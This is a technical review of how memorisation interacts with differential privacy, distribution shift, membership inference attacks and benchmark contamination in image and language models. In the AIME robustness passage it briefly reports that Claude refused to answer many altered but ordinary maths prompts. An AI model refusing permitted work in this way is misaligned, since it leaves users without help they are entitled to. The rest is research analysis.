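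Their experiments, at ε = 8, are better evidence. On simulated data with almost no core feature, ordinary networks could still do well when the patterns of different classes were distinct enough, but private ones could not. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ranked test images by how much each one added to the variation within its class. Ordinary networks were about equally accurate on typical and atypical images, while private networks were clearly less accurate on the atypical ones. Lost memorisation would explain this gap, but atypical images are also harder, so any method that trains a network less well might reduce accuracy most on them.

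Shi and colleagues describe this study as showing that DP-SGD can help on long-tailed data. It actually reports the reverse.

### Which assumptions decide the result

The four analyses differ in their activation functions, in whether they include clipping, and in whether memorisation can be useful.

| Analysis | Clipping | Slope of the activation function | Noise patches | Effect of private training |
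|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | No | Nearly 0, then 1 | No shared pattern | Helps when the core feature is weak, but not too weak |
| Ding and colleagues | No | Keeps rising | No shared pattern | Does not prevent memorisation |
| Xu and Chen | Yes | 1 | No shared pattern | Harms rare groups and weak features most |
| Zhang, Xie and colleagues | Yes | 1 | Shared within a class | Harms atypical examples most |

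Xu and Chen attribute the difference between their result and Shi and colleagues' to the number of dimensions, which is moderate in their own analysis and high in Shi and colleagues' more favourable one. The activation function probably matters at least as much. Privacy noise helps when ordinary training gets stuck before it learns the core feature and the memorised details are useless on new data. If ordinary training can already learn the core feature, the noise helps little and makes the weights less accurate. If the memorised details are useful, suppressing them hurts performance on new data.

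The unfavourable analyses are closer to practice, because real networks mostly use ReLUs or similar functions, private training clips gradients, and real datasets contain many rare but useful examples. However, all four networks are far simpler than real ones.

### The double effect of clipping on exceptions

None of these analyses includes a spurious feature, so they don't show how clipping affects a network that relies on one. In Bayat and colleagues' mechanism, the network memorises the exceptions, and training then no longer pushes it to learn the core feature. Clipping should weaken that memorisation, but it should also weaken the exceptions' push towards the core feature, because both are part of the same gradient and clipping scales the whole gradient down by one factor.

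Suppose that the 1,000 photographs of cows and camels all have the same length as input vectors, so that the length of each photograph's gradient is proportional to its remaining error. So far the network has learned to use only the background, from which it predicts the animal with 90% confidence. The error is therefore 0.1 on each of the 900 matching photographs and 0.9 on each of the 100 exceptions. A clipping threshold of 0.1 leaves the matching photographs' gradients unchanged and cuts those of the exceptions to a ninth of their length.

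| | No clipping | Clipping at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Net push towards the background | 90 − 90 = 0 | 90 − 10 = 80 |
| Push towards the core feature | 90 + 90 = 180 | 90 + 10 = 100 |
| Push towards memorising one exception | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Clipping slows memorisation, but it also weakens the push towards the core feature and makes the network rely more on the background. If the network learned only the background, its confidence in it would rise from 90% to about 99%, where the pushes balance again (900 × 0.011 ≈ 100 × 0.1). Clipping caused similar overconfidence in privately fine-tuned language models.

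Clipping can also have the opposite effect. In ordinary training, an exception contributes almost no gradient once the network has memorised it. With clipping, an exception that the network still gets wrong keeps contributing a gradient of size 0.1 at every step. Over many steps, this could add up to more than the large but brief contribution in ordinary training, although the privacy budget limits the number of steps. Clipping could therefore make the network either more or less reliant on the core feature, depending on how quickly the network memorises the exceptions in ordinary training and how long private training can continue.

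Privacy noise is more selective than clipping. With a noise multiplier of 1, the noise in a single step is enough to hide the gradient from a detail in one photograph, such as a bent fence post, but it hardly affects a gradient shared by 100 photographs.

The example also suggests why oversampling helped private training on CelebA so much. If the exceptions enter the batches nine times as often, their clipped push on the background rises from 10 to 90 and cancels the push from the matching photographs. The push towards the core feature returns to 180, while the noise still hides individual details.

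Studies of real gradients support part of this account. *SoftAdaClip* (2025) describes earlier findings that minority groups often have larger gradients, so clipping shrinks them more and turns the average update towards the majority's direction. Xu and Chen's clipping factor does not capture this effect because it depends on the length of the input but not on the size of the error. In their example, clipping affects the rare group's gradients least.

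Some methods adjust the clipping threshold during training and can lower it so far that it suppresses the gradients of minority groups and easily confused classes. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) sets a minimum for the threshold and reports significantly better accuracy on the worst-performing class.

Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025), in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, tested private training on data with a spurious feature. When they fine-tuned a pretrained network on CelebA with privacy budgets (ε) between 1 and 128, worst-group accuracy was higher at looser budgets. Stricter budgets should have done better if limiting memorisation were enough to make a network use the core feature. However, the result does not separate the effects of clipping and noise, and average accuracy also rose with ε. Worst-group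 accuracy did not show this pattern on Waterbirds, where they trained from scratch because ImageNet contains some of the same bird photographs.

### Public pretraining followed by private fine-tuning

A network that already has useful features has less to learn from the clipped and noisy gradients. To give a network these features, developers can train it in the ordinary way on public data. They can then fine-tune it with DP-SGD on the sensitive data, which is the only step that uses up privacy budget.

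Pretraining on public data can greatly improve the accuracy of privately trained networks. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025), a review of private training methods, lists a CIFAR-10 accuracy of 96.7% at ε = 1 for a network pretrained on ImageNet. The best result it lists without pretraining is 82.5% at ε = 8, a much weaker privacy guarantee. But every CIFAR-10 class also occurs in ImageNet, and there may be no public dataset that matches sensitive data so closely.

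Xu and Chen disagree with another team about what happens when the public and private data differ. In both studies, the test data come from the same source as the private training data and only the public data differ, so this is not the distribution shift discussed elsewhere.

Xu and Chen represent the divergence as a rotation by an angle θ, which mixes the core features of the two classes. At 90°, one class's new feature is the other class's old one, so the pretrained network starts out wrong. In their bound, the starting loss rises with θ and can exceed that of an untrained network. More training would reduce the effect of a bad start, but each private training step adds noise.

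They tested this by pretraining on upright images and then fine-tuning privately and testing on rotated ones.

| Rotation | MNIST | CIFAR-10, small network | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 70% | 91% |
| 22.5° | 97% | 59% | 66% |
| 45° | 94% | 51% | 43% |
| 67.5° | 94% | 49% | 37% |

Accuracy falls as the divergence grows, most steeply for the larger network. The table omits networks trained privately from scratch on the same rotated images, so it cannot show whether pretraining ever did harm.

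Thaker, Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning*, compared private training on pretrained features with private training from scratch. The features came from a CLIP model pretrained on two billion web images. They used three datasets unlike most of those images, one of tissue slides for tumour detection and two of aerial and satellite photographs. Without fine-tuning, the model did no better than chance on the tissue slides and on one of the satellite datasets. Private training on its features still beat private training from scratch on all three datasets, by up to 67 percentage points.

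Linear probing, which trains only a new last layer, worked better in private training than fine-tuning the whole network. Without privacy, full fine-tuning was better on both satellite datasets. The number of trained parameters may explain much of this reversal, because the length of the privacy noise vector grows with the square root of that number. For the satellite dataset with 45 classes, the last layer has about 23,000 weights and the whole network about 88 million, so at the same clipping threshold and noise multiplier the noise vector is about 60 times as long for the whole network.

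Thaker and colleagues explain the benefit with a linear model in which the public and private tasks can have completely different answers, as long as both depend on the same k combinations of the d input features. Those combinations can be estimated from public data, so private training estimates only k numbers. This reduces the privacy part of the error from the order of d²/(n²ε²) to k²/(n²ε²), though estimating the combinations adds a separate error. With d = 25 and k = 5, the privacy part is 25 times smaller.

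The two studies are compatible, because pretraining can become less useful as the data diverge and still be better than starting from scratch. Their theories also differ in what private training can change. In Xu and Chen's model, the rotated features are combinations of the two original ones, so a new last layer could separate the classes at any angle below 90°. But the model's second layer is fixed, so private training has to change the filters. Pretraining therefore probably helps as long as the pretrained network still represents the features that the private task needs, even if it uses them for different labels.

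The choice of public data also matters. Chen, Afonja and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning*, use part of the sensitive data to learn privately how much weight each public dataset should have in pretraining, and fine-tune on the rest. Because the two parts do not overlap, the ε of the whole procedure is the larger of the two steps' ε values. For chest X-rays, the chosen mixture raised the average AUC by up to 0.037 over the baselines, which included equal weights. For company emails, it lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 16%.

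None of these studies measured accuracy when the private training data and the test data came from different sources. A hospital could use pretraining to build a private model that is accurate for its own patients but fails at another hospital. The privately fine-tuned language model that was barely better than guessing on HANS had also been pretrained on public text.

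## Whether models robust to shift memorise less

If memorisation makes models more sensitive to distribution shift, robust models should memorise less. Several studies have tested this by training models with methods designed for robustness and measuring how much each model memorised. Estimating memorisation scores takes thousands of training runs, so most of these studies use membership inference attacks instead.

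### Membership inference as a measure of memorisation

One very simple attack guesses that an example was in the training set (a "member") whenever the model labels it correctly. Its membership advantage on an example is how often it guesses "member" when the example was in the training set, minus how often it does so when the example was left out. By definition, this difference equals the example's memorisation score.

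Most attacks use the model's loss or confidence, which contain more information. The simplest of these classifies an example as a member of the training set if its loss is below a fixed threshold. But hard examples tend to have a higher loss even after training, so a memorised white camel can have a higher loss than an ordinary cow that the network has never seen. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, compared seven attacks on CIFAR-100 networks with Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores. The higher an example's score, the less likely the loss attack and three other simple attacks were to identify it.

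The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) avoids this problem by setting a separate baseline for each example. The attacker trains many networks, half with the example and half without, and fits a normal distribution to the confidences from each half. The attacker then calculates which distribution better matches the target model's confidence on that example. LiRA was more successful on examples with higher memorisation scores. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 25.7% of members, compared with 0.14% for the loss attack, although their overall accuracies were fairly close, at 80% and 75%.

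### When the attack detects the shift

An attack also needs non-members for comparison. If these come from a different distribution, the attack may detect the shift rather than memorisation. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that ignores its training data and therefore cannot leak anything. If the members are books from before 2020 and the non-members are books from after 2023, an attacker can tell them apart by vocabulary and topic, and a careless auditor would mistake this for leakage by the program.

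The problem is especially serious in studies of robustness. Tople, Sharma and Nori (2019), in *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning*, analyse an attack that guesses "member" with probability 1 − loss/B, where B is the largest possible loss. With non-members from a shifted distribution, its advantage is

( L_shifted − L_training ) / B = ( L_shifted − L_fresh ) / B + ( L_fresh − L_training ) / B

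where L_fresh is the average loss on new data from the training distribution. The first term on the right is the shift gap, measured in loss, and only the second reflects memorisation. With B = 1 and losses of 0.05 in training, 0.15 on fresh data and 0.60 after the shift, the advantage is 0.55, of which memorisation contributes 0.10. A fragile model will therefore seem to leak more even if it has memorised nothing.

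*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) defines memorisation as the causal effect of including an example in the training set. The memorisation score is one such effect, where the outcome is whether the model predicts the correct label. A shift between members and non-members confounds the estimate of this effect, just as a drug trial is confounded if the treated patients were healthier to begin with.

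In one experiment, a membership inference attack on a CIFAR-10 network ranked members above non-members with an AUC of 0.72 when the members were 90% clean and 10% noisy images and the non-members had the opposite proportions. The AUC was 0.65 when the non-members came from the same mixture as the members. The difference was much larger for a small language model fine-tuned on the titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration. The AUC was above 0.95 when the non-members were titles from the second Trump administration, but about 0.6 when they were other Biden titles.

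Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing Without Retraining*, measured leakage with a parameter μ. Leakage is at most μ if detecting whether one example was in the training data is at least as hard as telling apart two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means μ apart. For a CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was 0.76 when the examples not used in training came from the training distribution, 1.51 when they were strongly brightened images, and 2.00 when they came from CINIC-10, a related dataset drawn mostly from ImageNet. These values correspond to attacks that are right 65%, 77% and 84% of the time.

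The flaw is also common in benchmarks for comparing attacks. *FiMMIA* (2025) tested several recent ones with simple classifiers that don't use the model. Such a classifier should do no better than chance if members and non-members have the same distribution, but most of the benchmarks had severe shifts between the two groups.

Even and colleagues correct for the shift by estimating π, the probability that an example is a member given only its content, and giving each non-member a weight of π / (1 − π). In their CIFAR-10 experiment, with equal numbers of members and non-members, a clean image has π = 0.9 and a weight of 9, while a noisy one has π = 0.1 and a weight of 1/9. The weighted non-members are then 90% clean, like the members. The correction reduced the AUC from 0.72 to 0.63, close to the 0.65 found without a shift. The correction cannot work if the members include kinds of input that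 are absent from the non-members, because there are no non-members of those kinds to reweight.

### The theorem on causal models

Tople and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect robust models to leak less. They compare a causal model, which uses only the direct causes of the label, with an associational model, which may use every feature. Here the causes are the core features. The paper proves three results:

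- If a developer adds the same amount of random noise to the parameters of both models, the causal model has an ε no larger than the associational model's.
- The highest membership advantage that any attack can achieve under any such shift is no greater against the noisy causal model than against the noisy associational one.
- As the training set grows, the membership advantage against a causal model goes to zero, even without added noise. Against an associational model, it need not.

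The first result comes from a bound on sensitivity, the most a model's parameters can change when one training example changes. For this kind of noise, ε is the sensitivity divided by the noise scale. With a noise scale of 0.1, a causal model with a sensitivity of 0.02 would have an ε of 0.2, and an associational model with a sensitivity of 0.05 would have an ε of 0.5.

The theorem's strongest assumption is that the data include every cause of the label and that the developer knows which features they are. This is plausible for some tables of medical measurements, but a photograph does not list a cow's shape as a separate feature. The proof about ε also requires a large enough dataset and a strongly convex loss, which has a single minimum. Deep networks do not have such a loss. Because the results concern worst cases, a particular associational model could still leak less than a particular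 causal one.

The third result depends on counting the shift as leakage. With unlimited data from one distribution, an associational model need not overfit either, so any remaining attack advantage comes from non-members that follow a different distribution. The experiments show the same thing. On simulated medical data, when non-members came from the training distribution, attack accuracy against an ordinary neural network fell to 50%, or chance, once the dataset had about 10,000 examples, so the attack could no longer detect overfitting. With shifted non-members, accuracy rose as the dataset grew, reaching as much as 80% at 50,000 examples, compared with less than 60% for the causal model.

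Tople and colleagues also used coloured digits, where colour predicts the label in 80 to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. An ERM network scored 87% in training and 16% in testing, and the attack on it was 66% accurate. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that support the same best classifier in every training environment, scored 70% in training and 69% in testing, and the attack on it was 53% accurate. A rule that used only colour would score about 85% in training and 10% in testing without memorising any images, so one would expect the ERM network's result from a spurious feature alone.

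### Methods for learning core features

In *The Connection between Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Privacy of ML Models*, Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021) dropped the assumption that the core features are known. They trained networks on handwritten digits rotated by 15 to 75 degrees and tested them on digits at 0 and 90 degrees. They did the same with pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST.

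Besides ERM and IRM, they tested several methods that compare images across angles. Random-Match trains the network to give similar representations to random pairs of images from the same class. Perfect-Match does this only for images of the same original drawing at different angles, which encourages the network to learn the drawing's shape. Perfect-Match needs to know which images share an original, so the paper treats it as an ideal case rather than a practical method.

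To measure how well each network had learned core features, the team ranked images by the distance between their representations. If a network recognises shape regardless of angle, the nearest neighbours of a tilted 7 should include the same 7 at other angles.

Perfect-Match had the highest accuracy after the shift, the lowest attack accuracy and the best core-feature score on both datasets. But higher accuracy after the shift did not always mean less leakage. Random-Match was more accurate than IRM on the new angles, yet it had a worse core-feature score and the attack against it was more successful. Across the methods, attack accuracy followed the core-feature score more closely than it followed accuracy after the shift.

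A network can be more accurate than another on new images and still leak more about its training data, because accuracy depends only on which label gets the highest probability, while the attack uses the exact loss. Suppose two networks each give the correct label a probability of 0.99 on every training image. On new images, the first always gives it 0.7. It makes no mistakes, but a threshold of 0.9 separates members from non-members perfectly. The second gives the correct label 0.99 on 80% of new images and 0.3 on the rest. It misclassifies that 20%, but those are the only new images the attack can distinguish from members, so the attack's accuracy is 60%.

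The results for chest X-rays were less clear. Mahajan and colleagues trained on images from two sources and tested on a third. In the training data, they had shifted every image without pneumonia downwards, which created a spurious feature. With two of the three test sources, attack accuracy broadly followed the drop in accuracy. With the third, CheXpert, a method called CSD had a larger drop than another method but similar attack accuracy. CSD separates weights shared by all training sources from source-specific ones. The team suggests that CSD had learned core features, but they had no way to measure this on X-rays.

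They could measure it on a synthetic dataset with one core and one spurious feature, where they also trained a model that never saw the spurious one. Under a mild shift, this model leaked less than ERM but was also less accurate, because the spurious feature was still useful. Under a severe shift, only methods that relied on the core feature were accurate.

All these leakage results have the flaw described above, because Mahajan and colleagues used a loss attack and took the non-members from the shifted test data. A network that recognises digits by shape has a similar loss at 0 degrees and at 45, so the attack finds little difference between members and non-members, whatever the network has memorised. This makes the attack a reasonable measure of core features, which is one of the uses the paper proposes, but poor evidence about memorisation. Reweighting could not correct the flaw, because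 no non-member has the same angle as a member. Using new digits at the training angles as non-members would have avoided it.

The paper's comparison at equal ε is more convincing because it does not need an attack. The team trained ERM and Perfect-Match with DP-SGD at values of ε from 1 to 10. At the same ε, Perfect-Match was consistently more accurate on the new angles, and its lead was large on the clothing images at the higher values of ε. The guarantees may not be exactly equivalent, since Perfect-Match's loss compares pairs of images, while standard privacy accounting assumes that each gradient comes from one example. Still, the result suggests that limiting the influence of single examples preserves much of the difference between good and bad features.

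### Group-robust training with similar memorisation

*Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* provides a cleaner test. Zhang and colleagues used LiRA, with non-members from the same distribution as the members, and measured leakage separately for each group. They compared ERM with GroupDRO and with last-layer retraining on a group-balanced subset of the training data. The attack identified training examples from some minority groups far more often than those from the majority. On CelebA, its AUC under ERM was 0.81 for blond men and 0.51 for dark-haired women.

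The table shows worst-group test accuracy, the gap between training and test accuracy on the worst group, and the share of members that the attack identified in the most exposed minority group. The attack's false-positive rate was about 3% on Waterbirds, where that group is tiny, and 0.1% on the other datasets.

| Dataset | Measure | ERM | GroupDRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy | 34.3% | 78.1% | 77.7% |
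| | Train-test gap | 15.8 points | 15.6 points | 8.2 points |
| | Members identified | 30.9% | 31.1% | 33.2% |
| CelebA | Worst-group accuracy | 42.7% | 86.1% | 84.0% |
| | Train-test gap | 20.2 points | 5.7 points | 5.4 points |
| | Members identified | 4.6% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| MultiNLI | Worst-group accuracy | 61.8% | 73.0% | 71.3% |
| | Train-test gap | 29.7 points | 12.4 points | 19.5 points |
| | Members identified | 8.3% | 9.1% | 7.8% |

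Both robust methods greatly improved worst-group accuracy, but the attack remained about as successful, with differences within the margin of error. The attack used comparison networks trained with ERM for all three methods, which would be more likely to understate leakage from the robust networks than to overstate it.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated memorisation on Waterbirds from how much training on an example changes the network's confidence in its label. ERM and last-layer retraining had nearly the same distribution of values. GroupDRO's values were similar for majority groups and higher for minority groups. With memorisation-aware training, by contrast, both worst-group error and estimated memorisation fell.

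This measure differs from the memorisation score, which depends only on whether the predicted label is right. Judging by its train-test gap, the worst CelebA group's average score probably fell from about 0.20 to 0.06 under GroupDRO. The attack could still succeed because confidence can change when the predicted label does not. If a network gives a blond man's correct label a probability of 0.6 without training on his photograph and 0.95 after training on it, his memorisation score is 0, but his presence in the training set is detectable. On Waterbirds, even the train-test gap stayed the same under GroupDRO, while worst-group accuracy rose by 44 points.

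GroupDRO and last-layer retraining seem to change mainly how a network uses its features, so the details it has stored about individual photographs remain. GroupDRO and ERM networks processed images almost as similarly as two ERM networks did, and last-layer retraining leaves the lower layers unchanged by design. Feldman and Zhang found that most memorisation happens in those lower layers.

The pattern was reversed in the study's private networks on CelebA, where the stricter privacy budgets (smaller ε) that lowered worst-group accuracy could also reduce leakage from that group. Average leakage was fairly stable, and on Waterbirds leakage hardly changed with ε.

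### Adversarial training and memorisation

Adversarial training can make a network more robust and also increase memorisation. Li and colleagues trained CIFAR-100 networks on images altered to cause errors, with each pixel allowed to change only slightly. The last column shows the share of training examples that LiRA identified as members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Training method | Accuracy on altered images | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Members identified |
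|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 100.0% | 70.3% | 34.2% |
| PGD-AT | 16.9% | 99.5% | 51.3% | 68.6% |
| TRADES | 19.7% | 98.0% | 49.0% | 60.2% |
| TRADES-AWP | 23.3% | 95.9% | 51.3% | 57.5% |
| AWP | 23.9% | 85.3% | 54.4% | 39.9% |

PGD-AT trains the network only on the altered images. TRADES also penalises differences between the network's outputs on the original and altered versions. The AWP methods also perturb the network's weights during training, so that its outputs depend less on the exact weights.

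Every adversarial method increased leakage. Li and colleagues argue that this happens because the network has to fit every small alteration of each training image, which gives each image more influence. They also estimated memorisation scores directly and found that PGD-AT generally raised them, especially for images that ordinary training had not memorised.

But among the adversarial methods, more robustness did not mean more leakage. AWP was the most robust on CIFAR-100 and leaked the least, though it was the least robust of the four on the house-number dataset SVHN.

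Adversarial robustness also differs from robustness to natural shift. Adversarial training covers only tiny changes to pixels. Moving a cow from grass to sand changes the image far more, and the training adds no pictures of cows on sand. A network that recognises cows by large areas of green could resist tiny pixel changes very well and still fail on a beach. These results show that adversarial robustness can increase memorisation, but they do not test robustness to a change of background, hospital or camera.

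### Which causal explanations remain

On Waterbirds, GroupDRO made the network far more accurate on its worst group without reducing memorisation by either measure. Memorisation alone therefore cannot determine how fragile a model is, and making a model more robust does not automatically make it more private.

Bayat and colleagues' mechanism remains plausible as one cause among several. Memorising the exceptions can weaken the pressure on a network to use a core feature, but a method that gives minority groups more weight can restore that pressure while the network still memorises. None of these studies removed memorisation while keeping everything else equal, so none tests the mechanism directly.

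Alternatively, fragility and memorisation may be largely separate problems in different parts of the network. Fragility would then depend on how the last layer weights the features, and memorisation on what the lower layers store. This fits the results for GroupDRO and last-layer retraining well. It does not easily explain the improvement from memorisation-aware training, although that may reflect the link between memorisation scores and the train-test gap.

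A third explanation is that learning core features reduces both memorisation and sensitivity to shift. If a network recognises camels by their shape, it can correctly classify a photograph of a camel on grass without having trained on it, so that photograph's memorisation score is low. Recognising shape also helps when the backgrounds change. Memorisation and sensitivity to shift would then tend to fall together without either causing the other. The CelebA results partly fit this explanation. The train-test gap shrank as the network made better use of core features, but the network still stored enough detail for the attack to work.

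Perfect-Match would be a good test of this third explanation because it changes the features themselves and not just their weights. Someone could run LiRA on Perfect-Match and ERM networks, using unseen digits at the training angles as the non-members. If Perfect-Match still leaked less, the shift could not explain its advantage. If the two leaked equally, better core features would explain its robustness but would not have reduced what it stored about individual images.

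## Memorisation and altered test questions in language models

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Memorisation scores require repeated retraining, and the model's training set is far too large for that. Even VaultGemma, a fairly small model that Google released in 2025, used a dataset of 13 trillion tokens. Researchers therefore usually check whether a model can recall text instead. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as near-exact retrieval of a token sequence the model has seen before, which typically works only if the wording of the prompt has changed little.

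Distribution shift is also harder to define, because a training set that covers much of the web has no clear boundary. Most studies take a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with known answers), rewrite or replace the questions, and measure how far accuracy drops. Many benchmarks are public, so their questions can end up in training data. Researchers call this contamination, and it is the same problem as leakage in image datasets.

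### Recall of benchmark questions by recent models

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks, each based on a problem that developers of a public code library have already fixed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 had 15 turns per task to draw out what GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorised. For some tasks, all three tested models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement.

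Such recall can raise a score. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not clearly specify, and the model recalled it from the library's release notes in its written reasoning. OpenAI did not estimate how much recall added to the overall score. It also found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of 138 tasks that an older model had often failed, so flawed tasks caused some of that model's failures.

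OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which a similar test found that models recalled less and reproduced no complete fix. OpenAI later reported that frontier models had raised their pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. These figures alone can't show whether the rise came from new ability, new contamination or both.

Models show similar signs of recall in mathematics. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models only the beginning of each question in MATH-500, a popular benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-7B accurately completed more than half the questions when given the first 60% of the text, and gave the correct final answer to 63.8% of them when given the first 80%.

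A model can also benefit from training on questions that resemble those in a benchmark without copying them. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's open training data for "semantic duplicates", which pose essentially the same problem in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

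The team then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the other half, which was not in the fine-tuning data in any form. When such duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, the team's estimate of how often they occur naturally, accuracy on unseen MuSR questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. Accuracy on a related benchmark, TrueDetective, did not improve. This is only weak evidence that the skill was narrow, because Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, close to the 24% expected from guessing.

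Recalling individual answers cannot explain the gain on the unseen half. The model probably learned patterns that many MuSR questions share. These patterns resemble spurious features if they fail on other benchmarks, and testing on new questions in the same style would not reveal that failure.

### Three explanations for a drop in accuracy

If a model answers 90% of a benchmark's questions correctly but only 75% of the rewritten versions, it may have memorised some of the original answers. The rewritten questions may also be harder, or the model may be brittle, meaning that unusual wording causes errors even on questions that were not in its training data.

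New questions of the same kind and difficulty can help to separate these explanations. Let A_pub be accuracy on the published questions, A_new accuracy on new ones, and A_alt accuracy after rewriting, which for simplicity is the same for both sets. Then

A_pub − A_alt = (A_pub − A_new) + (A_new − A_alt)

If the model answers 82% of the new questions correctly, memorised answers account for about 8 of the 15 points and the rewriting accounts for the other 7. The 8 points are a train-test gap, and only the 7 are a shift gap. Researchers can give both versions to people to find out whether the rewriting made the questions harder.

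Another test of recall is to change a question so that its answer changes. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) compares such edits with paraphrases, which keep the answer the same. For example, if James writes a 3-page letter to each of 2 friends twice a week, he writes 624 pages a year. Changing the letters to 4 pages makes the answer 832. A model that still answers 624 has probably recalled the original answer, while a brittle model might get even a paraphrase wrong.

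*MemoReason* (2026) makes a related comparison by replacing the names in documents with fictitious ones. All nine models became significantly less accurate on reasoning questions whose answers changed as a result, with drops of around 10% on questions that required inference. When the answers stayed the same, the changes ranged from a drop of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5. Unfamiliar names alone had a less consistent effect, which suggests that the models had partly relied on remembered facts about the real names, though this is different from remembering benchmark questions.

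Other results suggest that models can be brittle. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways. Most frontier models performed well, although Claude refused to answer many of the altered prompts. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Some failed because the changes disrupted how they split words into tokens. Their accuracy also fell on later problems when they had to solve several in a row, which suggests that they can fail even when the wording is unchanged.

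*Brittlebench* (2026) found that altered prompts lowered the quality of models' written reasoning, as rated by another model, and that better reasoning more often led to a correct answer. Altered prompts could therefore lower accuracy even if the models were not recalling memorised training data.

These causes are easy to confuse when they are measured with a single score. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) takes problems that a model always solves and tests several types of rewriting, including new names, irrelevant details and typos. It labels a problem "spurious" for that model if any type lowers accuracy by at least 25 points, and "robust" if none lowers it by more than 10. A problem could therefore be labelled "spurious" either because the model handles typos badly or because it memorised the answer.

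### Fresh arithmetic problems in GSM1k

By 2024, many researchers suspected that contamination was inflating benchmark scores. Two studies from that year measured both memorisation and the drop in accuracy on new or altered questions. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems designed to match the public benchmark GSM8K. Models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and several model families, including Phi and Mistral, did worse on GSM1k at almost every size. The frontier models of the time did about equally well on both.

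The team took unusual care to rule out harder questions:

- They matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers.
- People solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.07 from GSM8K.
- When people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, where guessing would give 20%.
- Two models from before GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both sets, although neither was strong at arithmetic.

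The researchers looked for memorisation by measuring how likely each model was to generate the text of GSM8K's test questions. Models that gave the text a higher probability tended to have larger drops in accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.36. This accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the ranks, or 36% if 0.36 is already the squared correlation, as the abstract states.

Some models were exceptions. Mixtral-8x22b gave the test questions the lowest probability of any model and its instruction-tuned version gave them the highest, but the two had similar drops. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but gave the questions a fairly low probability. The Llemma models gave them a high probability and had almost no drop, even though their training data contained a few GSM8K problems. Zhang and colleagues conclude that memorised questions only partly explain the drops. Developers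 may also have trained on similar problems or chosen the version of a model that scored best on GSM8K.

*Excess Separability* (2026) argues that the gap between GSM8K and GSM1k scores could still come from imperfect matching, from GSM1k being harder in some way that nobody matched, or from overfitting to the style of GSM8K. The checks make greater difficulty less likely but do not rule out the other two explanations. The more closely the two sets match, the less GSM1k tests distribution shift. If both come from the same distribution, a drop caused by leaked questions is a train-test gap.

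A large drop also did not mean poor performance. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama2-70B, a model more than 25 times its size.

### Logic puzzles with slight changes

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, controlled the training questions. They used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which some characters always tell the truth, the others always lie, and the solver must work out which characters are which. A program generated the puzzles and could change one statement so that the solution changed but the difficulty stayed about the same.

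Their measure, LiMem, is the share of puzzles that a model solves in the original form but not consistently after a change:

LiMem = accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles that it still solves after the change)

LiMem differs from the memorisation score because it compares versions of a puzzle rather than models trained with and without that puzzle. A model that reasons correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors on each version, would have a LiMem of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 without memorising anything. The useful comparison is therefore between LiMem on training puzzles and LiMem on unseen ones.

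After fine-tuning on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size, Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini generally had higher LiMem on training puzzles than on unseen ones. LiMem was about 0.5 on training puzzles with eight characters. Changing a puzzle's logic caused more failures than changing its wording. Accuracy was close to zero when the puzzle reversed the usual roles and made knights the liars.

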